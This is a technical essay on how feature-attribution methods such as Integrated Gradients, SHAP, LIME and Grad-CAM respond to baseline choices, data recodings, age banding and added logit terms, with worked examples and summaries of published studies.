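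Sundararajan and Najmi brought the condition to machine learning, with Celsius and Fahrenheit as their illustration. They also used it in a proof. If each feature is counted from its own baseline value, and its sign reversed where the input lies below the baseline, the baseline becomes a vector of zeros and the scores stay the same. So any baseline is a zero baseline in some encoding. The 2017 list of axioms for Integrated Gradients had not included the condition, although Mukund Sundararajan had a hand in both that list and the 2011 paper. (Kindermans and colleagues thank him and Ankur Taly, another author of Integrated Gradients, for feedback.)

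Affine scale invariance later helped repair the claim that Integrated Gradients is unique. The 2017 argument relied on a theorem about costs that never fall when demand rises, but a network's output can rise or fall as its inputs increase. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal*, showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to networks and that Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness proof has the same gap. They also pointed to earlier work that found other single paths satisfying every axiom on the 2017 list.

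Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then showed that among methods using a path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients both satisfies affine scale invariance and treats interchangeable features alike. Roughly, this is because a change of scale can put every feature's baseline at 0 and its input value at 1. The straight line is then the only path that keeps all the features equal throughout.

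### Moving the baseline with the data

For a constant shift, the proof that Integrated Gradients satisfies the condition takes three lines. As before, $f_2(u)=f_1(u-m)$, and this time the baseline moves from $x'$ to $x'+m$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IG}_i(x+m,\,x'+m,\,f_2)&=\big[(x_i+m_i)-(x'_i+m_i)\big]\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial u_i}\big(x'+m+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\\
&=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\\
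&=\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\,x',\,f_1)
\end{aligned}$$

The shift cancels in the bracket because it moves both ends of the path equally. It cancels in the integral because the slope of $f_2$ at any point $x$ equals the slope of $f_1$ at $x - m$. The proof doesn't require $m$ to be the same for every pixel, so it covers the checkerboard and the cat as well as the uniform shift. For a change of unit, the distance is multiplied by $c$ and the gradient is divided by $c$, so their product stays the same.

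In the two-feature network, the original baseline was $(0,0)$ and the scores were $(1.8,\,0.2)$. The shift of −1 moves the input to $(-0.1,\,-0.8)$ and should move the baseline to $(-1,\,-1)$. The features then lie 0.9 and 0.2 above the baseline, as before. The gradient is constant at $(2,1)$ along the path, so the scores are again $(1.8,\,0.2)$.

Converting the baseline also removes the effect of the $(-0.8,\,2.8)$ shift, which was chosen to produce a particular explanation. The shift moves the input to $(0.1,\,3.0)$ and the baseline to $(-0.8,\,2.8)$, so the distances between them are again 0.9 and 0.2, and the scores are again $(1.8,\,0.2)$. In the checkerboard experiment, the converted baseline is the checkerboard image itself, and using it would have removed the boxes from the heatmap.

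This answers the 2017 result for Integrated Gradients, but not for every method that failed. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule have a baseline of zero built into their formulas, so the user can't shift it with the data. If gradient times input used $x_i-x'_i$ in place of $x_i$, and $x'$ were shifted along with the data, the shift would cancel in the same way. But that would be a different method, and its user would have to choose a baseline.

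### A shift is only half the test

A method can pass the 2017 test and still depend on how someone recorded the data. Suppose the first feature of the original two-feature network is a length, recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The input $(0.9,\,0.2)$ becomes $(9,\,0.2)$, the first weight falls from 2 to 0.2, and the output is still 2.0. The table compares this change of unit with the shift of −1. The scores for PatternAttribution and SHAP are for features that, in the original data, vary independently and by equal amounts and average 0.5, and for a user who converts the data set along with the input.

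| Method | Original encoding | Shift of $(-1,\,-1)$ | First feature in smaller units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(2,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ | $(0.2,\,1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline left at zero | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, converted baseline | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ | $(1.8,\,0.2)$ |
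| PatternAttribution | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ | $(1.6,\,0.4)$ |
| SHAP | $(0.8,\,-0.3)$ | $(0.8,\,-0.3)$ | $(0.8,\,-0.3)$ |

The gradient passed the 2017 test without any adjustment, but switching to millimetres changes the second feature from looking half as important as the first to looking five times as important. Gradient times input is unaffected by the change of unit, because it multiplies a larger number by a proportionally smaller slope, but a shift changes it. Integrated Gradients with a baseline left at zero behaves like gradient times input here, because zero stays zero when the unit changes.

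A gradient is a rate of change per unit, so it correctly changes when the unit does, as a speed would. The mistake is to rank features by their gradients when they have different units, such as age and blood pressure in a patient's record. This matters less for pictures, because all pixels normally share one scale. Going from a 0–1 scale to a 0–255 scale divides every gradient by 255, and the heatmap looks the same once the colours are rescaled. SmoothGrad needs extra care because its noise level $\sigma$ is also in the units of the features, so a fixed level covers a wider or narrower neighbourhood after the conversion.

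PatternAttribution and SHAP are invariant to both changes because they compute their reference from the data. When someone shifts or rescales a feature throughout the data set, its average and its covariance with the output change accordingly. Sundararajan and Najmi state that SHAP values based on conditional averages always satisfy affine scale invariance. They also show that passing both tests isn't enough, because these values can be large for a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

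### Can a moved baseline undo a patterned shift?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the 2017 experiment and argued that comparing the black and zero baselines "lacks fairness", because the black baseline adapts to a uniform shift and the zero baseline does not. Tan therefore moved the zero baseline by the same amount as the data. The experiment used two shifts of size 0.5 on handwritten digits, one uniform and one in the shape of a cross. The moved baseline restored the original heatmap under the uniform shift but not under the cross. Tan concluded that a network adjusted to a non-uniform shift is an entirely new model, whose explanations can't reproduce those of the original.

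The first result agrees with the three-line proof, but the second contradicts it. If the first-layer biases cancel the cross exactly and the baseline moves by the cross, the two heatmaps must agree, apart from small errors in approximating the integral. So some assumption of the proof must have failed in the experiment.

A likely place for this to happen is a convolutional layer, where a filter's single bias can't correct a shift that varies by position. The shifted network then computes something different, so its predictions may change and there is no reason to expect its heatmaps to match. Tan trained both fully connected and convolutional networks but doesn't specify which produced the heatmaps. This diagnosis is derived from the formulas and isn't reported by Tan. If the network was fully connected, the discrepancy must have come from some other step.

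Tan's explanation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Tan fed each network images of uniform brightness and plotted the entropy against the brightness. The uniform shift moved the curve sideways by 0.5, while the cross changed its shape. Tan took the change of shape to mean that the path Integrated Gradients followed in the original network has no counterpart in the new one.

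That conclusion doesn't follow for a network that absorbs the cross exactly. Since $f_2(u)=f_1(u-m)$, a flat image in the second network corresponds to a flat image minus a cross in the first. The two curves are taken along different lines through the space of images, so their shapes can differ even though one function is a shifted copy of the other. The plot leaves out the path from the cross to the digit plus the cross because the cross isn't a flat image.

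The paper's main proposal is to use the image with the highest entropy as the baseline. This baseline can withstand non-uniform shifts, although Tan writes that all baselines fail under them. If $f_1$ has a single image of highest entropy, then the highest-entropy image for $f_2$ is that same image plus $m$, whatever pattern $m$ has. A baseline that depends only on the model's outputs therefore moves with the data automatically, provided that the search covers all images and not just flat ones. A real network may have several entropy peaks, in which case the search could end at a different one after the shift.

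### Who chooses the baseline?

Kindermans and colleagues could accept the proof and still defend their warning, because the user still has to choose the baseline. The proof helps only a user who knows that the data have shifted, knows by how much, and remembers to convert the baseline. Someone who receives a trained network and data already in their final form may not know that there was a shift.

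Users do rely on standard baselines. Tan lists zeros first among the most prevalent ones, and *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) describes all-zero images and random noise as the usual choices, because such images mean nothing to a person. An image of zeros is black only if the encoding represents black as zero. Tan's digits, for example, have values from −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white, a range chosen for better accuracy. Zero on that scale is a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. A user who follows the advice to take a black image and enters zeros would get the wrong image, even if no one was trying to manipulate the explanation.

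Tan also has some evidence that leaving the baseline at zero gives worse maps. For 100 test images, Tan searched for the flat baseline whose heatmap best agreed with a weighted vote of 17 saliency methods. In one network, the best baseline was near zero. After a uniform shift of the data and the first-layer biases, the best baseline moved in the direction of the shift, as it should if the objection is right. The vote is a rough standard, since several of the 17 methods are sensitive to shifts.

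Converting a baseline only preserves an earlier choice. The scores $(1.8,\,0.2)$ look like the right ones to restore because the example began with the first encoding and a baseline of zero. If it had begun with the second encoding and a baseline of zero, affine scale invariance would have preserved $(-0.2,\,-0.8)$ instead. That property makes explanations consistent across encodings, but it doesn't determine which baseline to start from.

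A black image can also be a poor baseline, even where black is encoded as black. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's integrated gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so any black pixel in the input scores zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a photograph of a blackbird, in which the bird's own pixels could receive no attribution for the label. Proposed remedies include averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline, using real training images as baselines, and gradually removing a blur from the image.

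Morasso and colleagues complain that the 2017 paper showed the zero baseline to be unreliable but gave no clear guidance on what to use instead. They review studies of brain scans, geoscience data and photographs in which different baselines produced different maps. They argue that a neutral input must lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier favours no class over another, and propose an algorithm that finds points on the boundary and then selects one for each input. They also warn against baselines far from the data, because the large distance dominates the scores and makes them similar for examples of opposite classes. So far they have tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

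Neutrality narrows the choice of baseline but rarely settles it, because a boundary contains many points. Suppose an application of the original two-feature network treats an output above 1 as a "yes". The points $(0.5,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ both lie on the boundary. For the input $(0.9,\,0.2)$, the first gives the scores $(0.8,\,0.2)$ and the second gives $(1.8,\,-0.8)$. Both sets add up to 1, the amount by which the output exceeds the threshold, but the second feature counts as raising the output in the first set and lowering it in the second. Such signs matter a great deal to Morasso and colleagues, who use the example of a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. A doctor should be able to learn from the sign whether a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, points towards health or illness.

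Choosing the boundary point nearest to the input as the baseline would give $(0.5,\,0)$ here, but which point is nearest depends on the units. If someone records the second feature in units a tenth the size, the nearest point becomes roughly $(0.4,\,0.2)$ in the original units, and the scores change to about $(1.00,\,0.00)$. A rule for choosing the baseline can therefore bring back the dependence on units that converting the baseline had removed.

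Tan's maximum-entropy baseline is also meant to be neutral. On a test Tan designed, it scored 0.321 for a fully connected digit classifier, against 0.272 for zeros and 0.250 for a black image. The test replaces important pixels with values from the maximum-entropy image and then measures the change in entropy, so it favours the maximum-entropy baseline. Even so, Gaussian noise did slightly better on a classifier of colour photographs, with 0.451 against 0.445.

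Sundararajan and Najmi would let the baseline depend on what the person reading the explanation wants to know, rather than look for a neutral input. For example, a rejected loan applicant can finish school but can't change their age, so a useful baseline would have the same age and a different education. Age then gets a score of zero because it is the same in the input and the baseline. A regulator who suspects age discrimination would need a baseline with a different age, even for the same model and applicant. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest drawing many from a distribution and averaging the scores, though the user must still choose the distribution.

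## Do ordinary choices in preparing data change explanations too?

A new unit or zero point is the mildest change analysts make to a column of data. They also square distances, take logarithms of incomes, group ages into bands and merge small categories into "other". Taking the logarithm or square of positive numbers is reversible, so the recoded column holds the same information as the original. Bands and merged categories lose information, because nobody can recover an age of 34 from "30 to 39".

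If a recoding is reversible, adding a step that undoes it before the data reaches the model keeps every prediction the same. A recoding that loses information often cannot be undone this way, so the explanation may change because the predictions did.

### Squares and logarithms

Take again the product of two features, $f(a,b)=ab$, at the input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$, where Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half.

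Now suppose an analyst stores $u=a^2$ instead of $a$ and rewrites the model to match, as $g(u,b)=\sqrt u\,b$. Every output stays the same. The input is still $(1,1)$ and the baseline still $(0,0)$, because 1 and 0 are their own squares. But the scores change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u=\int_0^1\frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt\alpha}\,d\alpha=\frac13,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_b=\int_0^1\sqrt\alpha\,d\alpha=\frac23$$

This happens because a straight path in one coding is curved in the other. On the new path $u$ and $b$ rise together, so $a=\sqrt\alpha$ rises sooner than $b=\alpha$. When $b$ has risen a quarter of the way, $a$ has already risen half. Much of the rise in $a$ adds little to the product because $b is still small, whereas most of the rise in $b$ happens once $a$ is large, so $b$ gets more of the credit.

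If the analyst stores $a^p$, the scores are $\tfrac{1}{1+p}$ and $\tfrac{p}{1+p}$. They always add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $a$ gets a tenth of the credit when $p=9$ and nine tenths when $p=\tfrac19$.

| Method | Data hold $a$ | Data hold $a^2$ | Data hold $\sqrt a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(1,\,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ |
| Gradient times input | $(1,\,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\,1)$ | $(2,\,1)$ |
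| Integrated Gradients | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac23,\,\tfrac13)$ |
| Baseline Shapley | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12)$ |

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives formulas for models containing the term $x_1x_2^2$. The last two entries in the right-hand column also follow from these formulas.

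A baseline of zero doesn't work with a logarithm, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Suppose both features start at 1, and that $a$ rises to 100 and $b$ to 2. The product rises by 199, and Integrated Gradients attributes 148.5 of this to $a$ and 50.5 to $b$. If the analyst takes the logarithm of both features, the scores become about 173 and 26. Baseline Shapley gives 148.5 and 50.5 with or without the logarithm.

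Integrated Gradients violates input invariance here, because the explanation changes even though the model's outputs are the same for every person. The baseline was transformed along with the data, so a mismatched baseline can't have caused these changes. Affine scale invariance doesn't prevent them, since it covers only recodings that multiply a feature by a constant and add a constant.

Converting the path along with the baseline, which a defender could argue is the user's responsibility, restores the scores of one half each. In the new coding, the converted path is the curve $u=\alpha^2$, $b=\alpha$. But someone must first choose the coding in which the path is straight, and income, for example, could reasonably be in dollars or in logarithms.

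### Why Shapley values survive a reversible recoding

Baseline Shapley uses the model's output only at points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value. For $ab$ there are four such points, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. The output rises only when both features have their input values. Each feature is the last to switch to its input value in half the orders, so each gets an attribution of one half. Recoding $a$ as its square changes how each point is written but not the output there.

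The same argument works for any model. Let $\tau_i$ be a reversible recoding of feature $i$, and let $g$ be the model rewritten for the recoded data. For every set $S$ of features that have arrived,

$$v_g(S)=g\big(\tau_S(x_S),\,\tau_{N\setminus S}(x'_{N\setminus S})\big)=f\big(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S}\big)=v_f(S)$$

The Shapley formula uses nothing but these values, so the scores can't change.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe a link between Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley that shows where the dependence on coding comes from. They divide each feature's change from baseline to input into many small equal steps and treat each step as a separate player. For a smooth function, the players' Shapley values, summed for each feature, approach Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink. Equal steps in $a$ are unequal steps in $a^2$, so recoding $a$ as $a^2$ can change the attributions. Baseline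 Shapley moves each feature from baseline to input in a single step, so it has no step sizes that recoding could change.

A recoding can also make the two methods disagree where they used to agree. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the methods' cost-sharing counterparts always agree on a function only if it is a sum of products, with no variable repeated within a product, plus separate functions of single variables. The function $ab$ has this form, but replacing $a$ with $\sqrt u$ gives $\sqrt u\,b$, which doesn't. In economics, Sprumont (1996) had already proposed the stronger kind of invariance as a requirement. *Ordinal Cost Sharing* proposed that cost shares should stay the same under every transformation that preserves the nature of the problem, not just a change of units.

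SHAP values based on conditional averages are also unchanged by recoding, for a slightly different reason. If $a$ is never negative, knowing that $a=3$ is the same as knowing that $a^2=9$, so the average output is the same given either fact. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives a short proof for scores that divide up the variance of a model's output over a whole data set. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves the same for single predictions, assuming the recoding and its inverse are smooth.

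These proofs require the user to convert the existing reference data rather than choose new data. Suppose $a$ takes the values 0, 1 and 5, and the baseline is its average, 2. A user who squares the column and then recomputes the average gets about 8.67, which corresponds to $a\approx2.94$, and so has moved the baseline without noticing. The proofs also assume that someone rewrites the old model for the new data. Amoukou and colleagues point out that retraining on recoded data generally produces a different model, which may warrant a different explanation.

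Owen and Prieur also show that such scores give two features equal importance if each determines the other, even if the model uses only one of them. A table that lists education both as a category and as a number contains two such features.

Baseline Shapley avoids that problem, but its jumps can produce unrealistic inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi note that it mixes black pixels with original ones in a photograph, while Integrated Gradients uses dimmer versions of the whole picture. For tabular data, Feng and colleagues still prefer Baseline Shapley, mainly because Integrated Gradients needs a differentiable model and so can't explain decision trees.

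### One category, several columns

Many models can't take a category such as "Asian" as input, so analysts use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. The encoding is reversible, but it adds players to the Shapley calculation.

Suppose a model outputs $x$ for members of category A and 0 for everyone else. The input has $x=1$ and category A, and the baseline has $x=0$ and category B. If one column holds the category, Baseline Shapley gives $x$ and the category one half each. If the category is split into columns $z_A$ and $z_B$, a programmer could write the model as $x\,z_A$ or as $x\,z_A(1-z_B)$. Both formulas give the correct output for every real person, since nobody belongs to both categories. The first still gives $x$ one half, but the second splits the credit equally among three columns, so $x$ gets one third and the two category columns together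 get two thirds.

Amoukou and colleagues show that the common practice of adding up the scores of one-hot columns is generally wrong for conditional SHAP values too. In their simulation, the summed score for a categorical feature often had the wrong sign, and the scores of the other features also changed. They instead treat all the columns of a categorical feature as a single player. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this by making the encoding part of the model being explained, so that SHAP receives only the original features.

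### Ages in bands

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested recodings that lose information. They grouped ages into bands of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and merged racial categories in various ways. They used 2018 survey data from Virginia, with 46,144 records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting whether a person has public health insurance. The classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

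The researchers kept the classifier fixed, divided ages into 12 equal-width bands, and replaced each age with the median of its band. For one person, this moved age from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking and lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.37, although both explanations still pointed to the class that the classifier had predicted. For a 22-year-old in the insurance data, banding made the score for age negligible.

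Hwang and colleagues imagine four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Suppose the model's output rises by 0.1 for each year of age, regardless of the other features. The average age is 40, so SHAP gives the youngest applicant's age a score of $0.1\times(30-40)=-1$. If the ages are split into two groups, under 50 and 50 or over, and each age is replaced by its group's median, the three younger applicants all become 40. The average rises to 42.5, and the youngest applicant's score shrinks to $0.1\times(40-42.5)=-0.25$. That score is right for the altered data, but it treats a 30-year-old as if they were 40.

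The same study reports that age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking. In these experiments, the researchers trained a new classifier on each coding, so the figure combines the effects of changing the data and changing the model. The income data have only eight features, so age could fall 20 places only because one-hot encoding gives each category its own place in the ranking.

Race started with four categories: White, Black, Asian and other. In the insurance data, merging these into two categories, "White or Black" and "Asian or other", brought the importance of race close to zero. A classifier can't respond to a difference that is no longer in its input. Hwang and colleagues say they kept the classifier fixed, but in their formal description it is trained on the recoded feature, so it is hard to be certain what changed.

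Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on age could search for the age bands that most lower age's importance rank. When Hwang and colleagues used bands found this way, the SHAP scores no longer reproduced the original predicted class for about 11% of people in the income data with two bands, and about 5% with six or seven. In the insurance data, the figures were about 6% and 3%. For merged racial categories, they were at most 2%. These percentages approximate the share of predictions that changed, because the SHAP scores plus the base value equal the model's output on the recoded data.

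Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, examined what such an explanation describes. Let $q$ replace an age with the midpoint of its band, and let $B$ be the reference data from which SHAP fills in missing features. Then

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\mathrm{SHAP}\big(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)\big)$$

Explaining the model with banding in front of it is the same as explaining the unchanged model for a person of a different age, compared with reference people whose ages have also changed. This is because SHAP builds its test cases by combining values from $x$ with values from $B$, and banding before or after this step gives the same test cases.

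So in this version of SHAP, banding can change a score only if it changes the model's output for at least one of those combinations. Hwang and colleagues' fixed-classifier results for age therefore don't show a violation of input invariance, because the recoding changed the outputs that SHAP was explaining.

Patel also measured the size of the effect, using census data and a random forest, another kind of model built from decision trees. With three equal-width bands, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2. Across six ways of banding age, the predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. The score for age typically moved 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did when Patel reran SHAP with different random samples. The rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation was at least 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. So the fall from first to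 fifth place in Hwang and colleagues' example shouldn't be taken as typical, at least for a fixed model. Someone comparing the sizes of the scores would notice the effect of banding much more often than someone reading only the top of the list.

Patel ran the same test on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. LIME's scores for age moved less than SHAP's, but they also varied more from run to run, and banding had a larger effect than a rerun in only two of the six conditions. LIME may therefore seem stable partly because noise hides the effect of banding. By default, LIME also sorts every numerical feature into four bands, so a user who never bands the data may still get an explanation of banded features.

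Conditional SHAP values can violate input invariance when someone coarsens the data. For example, a model outputs 1 for anyone aged 50 or over and ignores height. The data cover four people aged 31, 38, 52 and 59, with heights of 171, 180, 172 and 181 cm respectively. Only the 52-year-old is exactly 172 cm tall, so knowing either that person's age or height raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, and each feature scores 0.25. If the analyst rounds heights down to the nearest 10 cm, the 52-year-old has the same height as the 31-year-old, and knowing height alone leaves the average at 0.5. Age now scores 0.5 and height scores 0. The predictions haven't changed, but the new explanation describes the model better because it gives no credit to a feature the model ignores.

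The example is an extreme case of a problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found in data on 442 people with diabetes. Adding a tiny amount of noise made every value unique, and all ten features then received identical scores, although the linear model used only three of them. Treating nearby values as equal reduced the problem, but the scores then depended on how close values had to be to count as equal, and Sundararajan and Najmi had no rule for choosing that threshold.

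### The same brain data, a different distance

An analyst can also leave the data unchanged and change how a model measures the distance between two examples. Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues studied this choice with brain scans and electrical recordings (EEG) in *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026). They represented each person by a table of correlations between parts of the brain image, brain regions or electrodes, then compared people using Frobenius distance and trace distance. Frobenius distance combines the squared differences between the entries of two tables, while trace distance depends on the directions in which the tables differ as a whole.

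For each distance $d$, they trained a support-vector machine, which classifies a person $s$ by similarity to people $t$ in the training data:

$$K(s,t)=e^{-\gamma\,d(s,t)^2}$$

To explain a decision, they suppressed one brain part or electrode at a time and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and the rank correlations between the two sets of explanations. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person.

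| Data | AUC, Frobenius and trace | Correlation of overall importance | Correlation of differences between patients and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI, Alzheimer's disease | 0.825 and 0.826 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Functional MRI, autism | 0.709 and 0.718 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| EEG, Alzheimer's disease | 0.698 and 0.688 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The AUCs are nearly equal, but they are averages, and the classifiers disagreed about some individuals. They gave the same label to 95.3% of people in the structural MRI data and 86.7% in the functional MRI data. The distance is part of the classifier, so changing it produced a different model, and this isn't a failure of input invariance. Some of the disagreement between explanations may also come from the calculation, which was exact for Frobenius distance but approximate for trace distance. Amoroso and colleagues checked the approximation on the structural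 MRI data and found that it gave similar rankings there.

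## Can two models predict alike and still be explained differently?

The two brain-scan classifiers disagreed about some people, so their explanations could reasonably differ too. A harder case is a pair of models that give the same predictions for the same inputs, when nobody has shifted or recoded the data. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests networks whose parameters change while their function doesn't, and describes the 2017 constant shift as an input-side analogue of such tests.

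Implementation invariance requires identical explanations only for models whose outputs are equal on every possible input. Two models can predict alike without meeting this condition. They can produce the same probabilities from different logits, or agree on all real data but differ on inputs that never occur.

### One function added to every logit

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, realistic or not, because the softmax cancels any shift the logits share. Adding $g$ does change the gradient of each logit, from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, its gradient can add almost any pattern to the saliency map.

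Suppose a model has two features, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with logits $2a$ and $b$. Adding $5b$ to both logits gives $2a+5b$ and $6b$. At the input $(1,1)$, the logits change from 2 and 1 to 7 and 6, but the probability of the first class stays at 0.73. The gradient of the first logit changes from $(2,0)$ to $(2,5)$, so $b$, which seemed irrelevant, now seems more important than $a$. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two maps here. Both maps are complete because they sum to 2 and 7, the amounts by which the first logit rises from the baseline to the input in each model.

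Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this with Grad-CAM, a popular method, on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Grad-CAM uses the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid with many channels that each respond to a different pattern in the picture. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps the positive values. The result is a coarse heatmap, a type of class activation map.

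Lerma and Lucas made every logit depend, by the same amount, on the activity in the top-left cell of the grid. In one photograph, the heatmap for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the top-left corner, and in another, the heatmap for a dog moved to the same corner. The probabilities and the heatmaps computed from them did not change. The paper shows only a few pictures, but the same result follows from the algebra for any picture.

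Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the loss depends on the probabilities, which the term doesn't affect. For the same reason, Lerma and Lucas think two ordinary training runs could accidentally end in equal probabilities but very different logit gradients. They don't report a case where this happened.

They also distinguish this effect from a better-known one. A network may recognise horses by a watermark that appears on many horse pictures, and a good heatmap will highlight the watermark, even if that looks odd. In the altered VGG19, the top-left corner has no special influence on the probabilities, so a heatmap that highlights it misrepresents the model.

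Whether implementation invariance applies here depends on what counts as the model's output. If the output is the logits, the two networks have different outputs and may receive different maps. If it is the probabilities, the networks are equal on every input, and a method that explains logits violates the axiom. Lerma and Lucas (2023) concluded in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that Integrated Gradients must explain probabilities to satisfy the axiom.

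### Why do ordinary maps look sensible?

If a logit's gradient can take almost any form, it is strange that the maps of ordinary networks so often pick out the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proposed an answer that starts from a second way of reading the logits. Define a joint probability density over images and classes,

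$$p(x,c)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing by the sum over classes gives back the softmax, so this density agrees with the classifier's predictions. It also describes which images are typical of each class, although nobody trained the network to do that. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes the constants:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x S_c(x)$$

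On this reading, a logit's gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its class. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes how plausible the picture is overall under the model but not which class the model predicts, and ordinary training rewards only the choice of class. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that saliency maps look sensible when this implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

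The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with four versions of an 18-layer network. One was trained normally, and each of the other three had an extra objective that pulled the implicit density towards the data, pushed it away, or penalised large gradients. To judge the densities, they started from random images and changed them step by step to raise one class's logit, then checked whether a separately trained classifier recognised the results.

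| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Large gradients penalised | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks with better densities also had better maps. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's average value, these networks kept more of their accuracy. The network with the worst density had the noisiest maps.

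Such networks might simply handle missing pixels better, so a second test used every set of maps to explain the same ordinary network. The maps from the pulled-together and gradient-penalised networks identified that network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the link between density and good maps. But it also means the maps' quality may come largely from what they capture about pictures in general, which is a problem for anyone using them to learn about a particular model.

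The hypothesis also doesn't fully explain ordinary networks. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret didn't know why standard training would bring the density close to the data at all. They suggested that standard training may include a mild gradient penalty of its own. They advised practitioners to avoid logit gradients or, failing that, to use networks trained in one of the two ways that improved the maps.

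Testing saliency maps by deleting pixels raises a related problem. If the tester records the drop in a logit, this measures how much less likely the picture has become under the classifier's implicit density. A drop in probability or accuracy better measures the classifier's behaviour.

### Explaining probabilities or differences

Because $g$ is the same in every logit, subtracting one logit from another removes it. The gradient of a probability does this automatically:

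$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i}=P_c\sum_k P_k\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

Each term is the difference between the class and a competing class, weighted by the competing class's probability. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same formula for Grad-CAM heatmaps that still include their negative values. The table shows the results of applying the remedies to the two-feature model at $(1,1)$.

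| What the gradient explains | Logits $2a$ and $b$ | With $5b$ added to both |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | $(2,\,0)$ | $(2,\,5)$ |
| First logit minus second | $(2,\,-1)$ | $(2,\,-1)$ |
| First probability | $(0.39,\,-0.20)$ | $(0.39,\,-0.20)$ |
| Logarithm of first probability | $(0.54,\,-0.27)$ | $(0.54,\,-0.27)$ |

The original logit map gives $b$ a score of zero, although raising $b$ makes the second class more likely and therefore the first less likely. The other three rows show this effect.

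The drawback of explaining probabilities is that their gradients almost vanish when the model is confident. At the input $(5,0)$, the first class has a probability of about 0.99995, and the gradient is roughly $(0.00009,\,-0.00005)$. With two classes, rescaling the map recovers the pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that in a large network, noise left over from training can easily swamp such small gradients. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, explains logits partly because language models are often very confident about the next word. However, explaining logits causes the method to miss parts of the network that work by suppressing an answer.

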